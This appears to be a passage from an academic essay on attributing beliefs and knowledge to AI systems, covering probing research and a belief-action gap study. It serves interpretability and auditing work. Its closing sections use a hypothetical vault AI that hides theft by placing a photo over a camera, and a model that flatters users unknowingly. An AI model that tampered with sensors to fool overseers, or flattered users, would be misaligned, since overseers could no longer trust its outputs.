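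The long-term aim is thought logging, in which a second system would use the computational facts about an AI system, and any relevant facts about its environment, to list its attitudes over time. For a chess-playing system, Chalmers imagines a log that records the goal of winning, then 80% confidence that a certain move will win, then the goal of making that move. Chalmers also counts simpler states as generalised attitudes, so a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have the goal of reaching 70. Including these states avoids disputes about whether AI systems have minds, but it sets a much weaker standard than Cummins's, since a thermostat can't use its reading as a premise in further reasoning.

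To compile a log, researchers need to know what gives a state its content. According to Chalmers, most theories appeal to information (what a state correlates with) or use (what it leads the system to do). Information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. A cell in the visual system that responds reliably to edges, for instance, plausibly represents edges. Use works better for abstract concepts but often leaves several interpretations open. For example, a traveller who takes an umbrella might expect rain and want to stay dry, or expect sun and want shade. Chalmers reports that theories increasingly combine information and use.

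Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, give another reason not to rely on correlation alone. They cite a proof by Gröger and colleagues that accidental correlations become more numerous as models grow. A probe's success on a very large model is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, unless researchers control for these correlations.

Combining information and use would also help with Cummins's problem, although in his 1996 theory use determines the target and the attitude, while structure determines the content. A thought log needs all three, and current methods supply some better than others. Chalmers notes that probes need examples whose truth researchers already know, and that it isn't obvious how to extend probes from beliefs to goals. In 2024, Feng and colleagues made one advance by training separate probes for names and countries, and another to detect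 which name went with which country. Together, the probes could recover a proposition such as "Greg lives in Italy".

### Experiments that decode beliefs

Researchers often use "belief" in a narrower sense than Cummins did. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave models sequences produced by random processes with hidden states. An ideal observer of a sequence would track how probable each hidden state is, and the paper calls this set of probabilities a belief state. Linear probes recovered the belief states from the models' activations. The probes did very badly when the researchers shuffled the belief states or substituted random ones, so they had not simply fitted noise. This result establishes that the information is present in the activations, but Cummins would also ask what the models can do with it.

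Other experiments look for a model's judgement of what is true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), researchers trained a probe on plain true and false statements, then applied it to models that were playing a role. On statements presented as chat, the probe still came close to the best achievable score of about 0.98. A second probe, for what people of a given era believed, picked out a direction almost at right angles to the first. This suggests that a model can keep a character's opinions separate from whatever the truth probe detects, much as a predictor might represent both a guard's belief and the diamond. But the paper warns that the truth probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is.

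*Not One Belief* (2026) trained a probe on a model's first answer to a question, then applied the same probe after the user replied. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's reading moved with the answer the model kept. The truth doesn't change when a user objects, so the probe seems to track the model's current commitment. That makes it more like a measure of belief, but less useful to an auditor who wants a record of the facts that conversation can't alter.

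Correct choices are not enough to show what a model believes either. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) points out that a model with incorrect beliefs may follow the same policy as one that updates its beliefs correctly. The paper therefore compares the model's choices with those of an ideal reasoner and also uses probes to look for the model's initial probabilities, its assessment of new evidence and its updated probabilities.

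*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether beliefs guide action. The researchers put gpt-oss-20b, an openly available model, in a nine-by-nine grid where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. At each step, the model saw the whole grid, reasoned in text and chose one of four directions. The researchers used probes to estimate the model's beliefs about where it was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They also inferred from its choices how much it valued each position.

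These estimates let them calculate a belief-action gap, the value the model loses by acting against its own decoded beliefs:

$$R=\max_{a'}\ \mathbb{E}[V(a')]-\mathbb{E}[V(a)].$$

Here $a$ is the action taken, $V(a)$ is the estimated value of the position it leads to, and the average is weighted by the decoded probabilities. Suppose the probes give an 80% chance that the model is beside the key and a 20% chance that it is beside the door. Moving left is worth 1 beside the key and 0 beside the door, while moving right is worth 0 beside the key and 1 beside the door. On average, moving left is worth 0.8 and moving right is worth 0.2, so a model that moves right has a gap of 0.6.

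Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 before the model reasoned to 0.268 afterwards. The model's better actions did not seem to come from a clearer representation of its position, because the probes' accuracy on its exact location fell from 34.8% to 13.1% in situations outside their training data.

The size of the gap is less certain than it appears from these figures because it depends on the inferred values. Those values correctly predicted only 29.2% of the model's actions before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, while random guessing among four directions would get 25%. The probes for the key were 100% accurate before reasoning, but their task was easy because the prompt had just told the model whether it had the key.

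Okcu and colleagues also tried to change the model's actions. They could predict fairly well from its activations during reasoning how settled it was on a choice, but adding a direction associated with a particular action produced that action only 3.6% of the time, no more often than a random direction did. Inserting a sentence into the reasoning to endorse the model's second choice worked every time when the model was undecided, and 62.5% of the time when it was almost certain. The researchers acknowledge that the failed edits don't show that the model fails to use its internal information. How settled a model is differs from which action it prefers, so activations that reveal how settled it is may be a poor place to change its preference.

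In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction but went that way anyway. The researchers asked for the report in a separate run, so it shows what the model can work out when asked, but not what information it was using when it moved. The mismatch therefore isn't clear evidence that the model had knowledge that failed to guide its action.

### What a definition of knowledge would need

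Cummins's approach suggests a rough definition of knowledge for models, on which a model knows that P if P is true and the best explanation of what the model can do attributes to it a state with the content P. This definition needs three additions.

The first is a target. The vault's AI system considers many plans that it never carries out. If a state represents a photo over the camera's lens as part of a rejected plan, the system has only supposed that the photo is there. To know about the real camera, it must apply the representation to that camera.

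The second is a role in guiding output. The output need not be a report, since a system may use information without reporting it. But requiring only one use sets a low standard. The edited GPT-J used its new fact for travel advice but not for naming the tower in Rome. Listing the tasks for which a model can use a fact would be more accurate than saying that it either knows the fact or doesn't. For the vault, an auditor would ask whether the state that represents tampering affects which plan the system chooses.

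Finally, the definition needs a standard for choosing between interpretations. Cummins never defined direct interpretation, and both the translator and the simulator fit the training data. Comparisons with untrained networks would rule out some bad mappings, but deciding between the rivals requires cases in which they disagree. Researchers could stage a theft hidden by a well-fitted photo, so that they know where the diamond is and a viewer doesn't. They could then change the state that the translator reads as representing the photo and check whether the network's predictions change as that reading implies. These tests can cover only tricks that people know how to stage, so for anything cleverer the auditor has to rely on the explanation continuing to hold.

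Such a definition would deliberately leave out inexplicit information. Under it, a model that flatters its users without representing flattery would not know that it flatters them, so even a perfectly honest reporter of its knowledge would not mention the flattery. The auditor would have to find it in the model's behaviour or weights.
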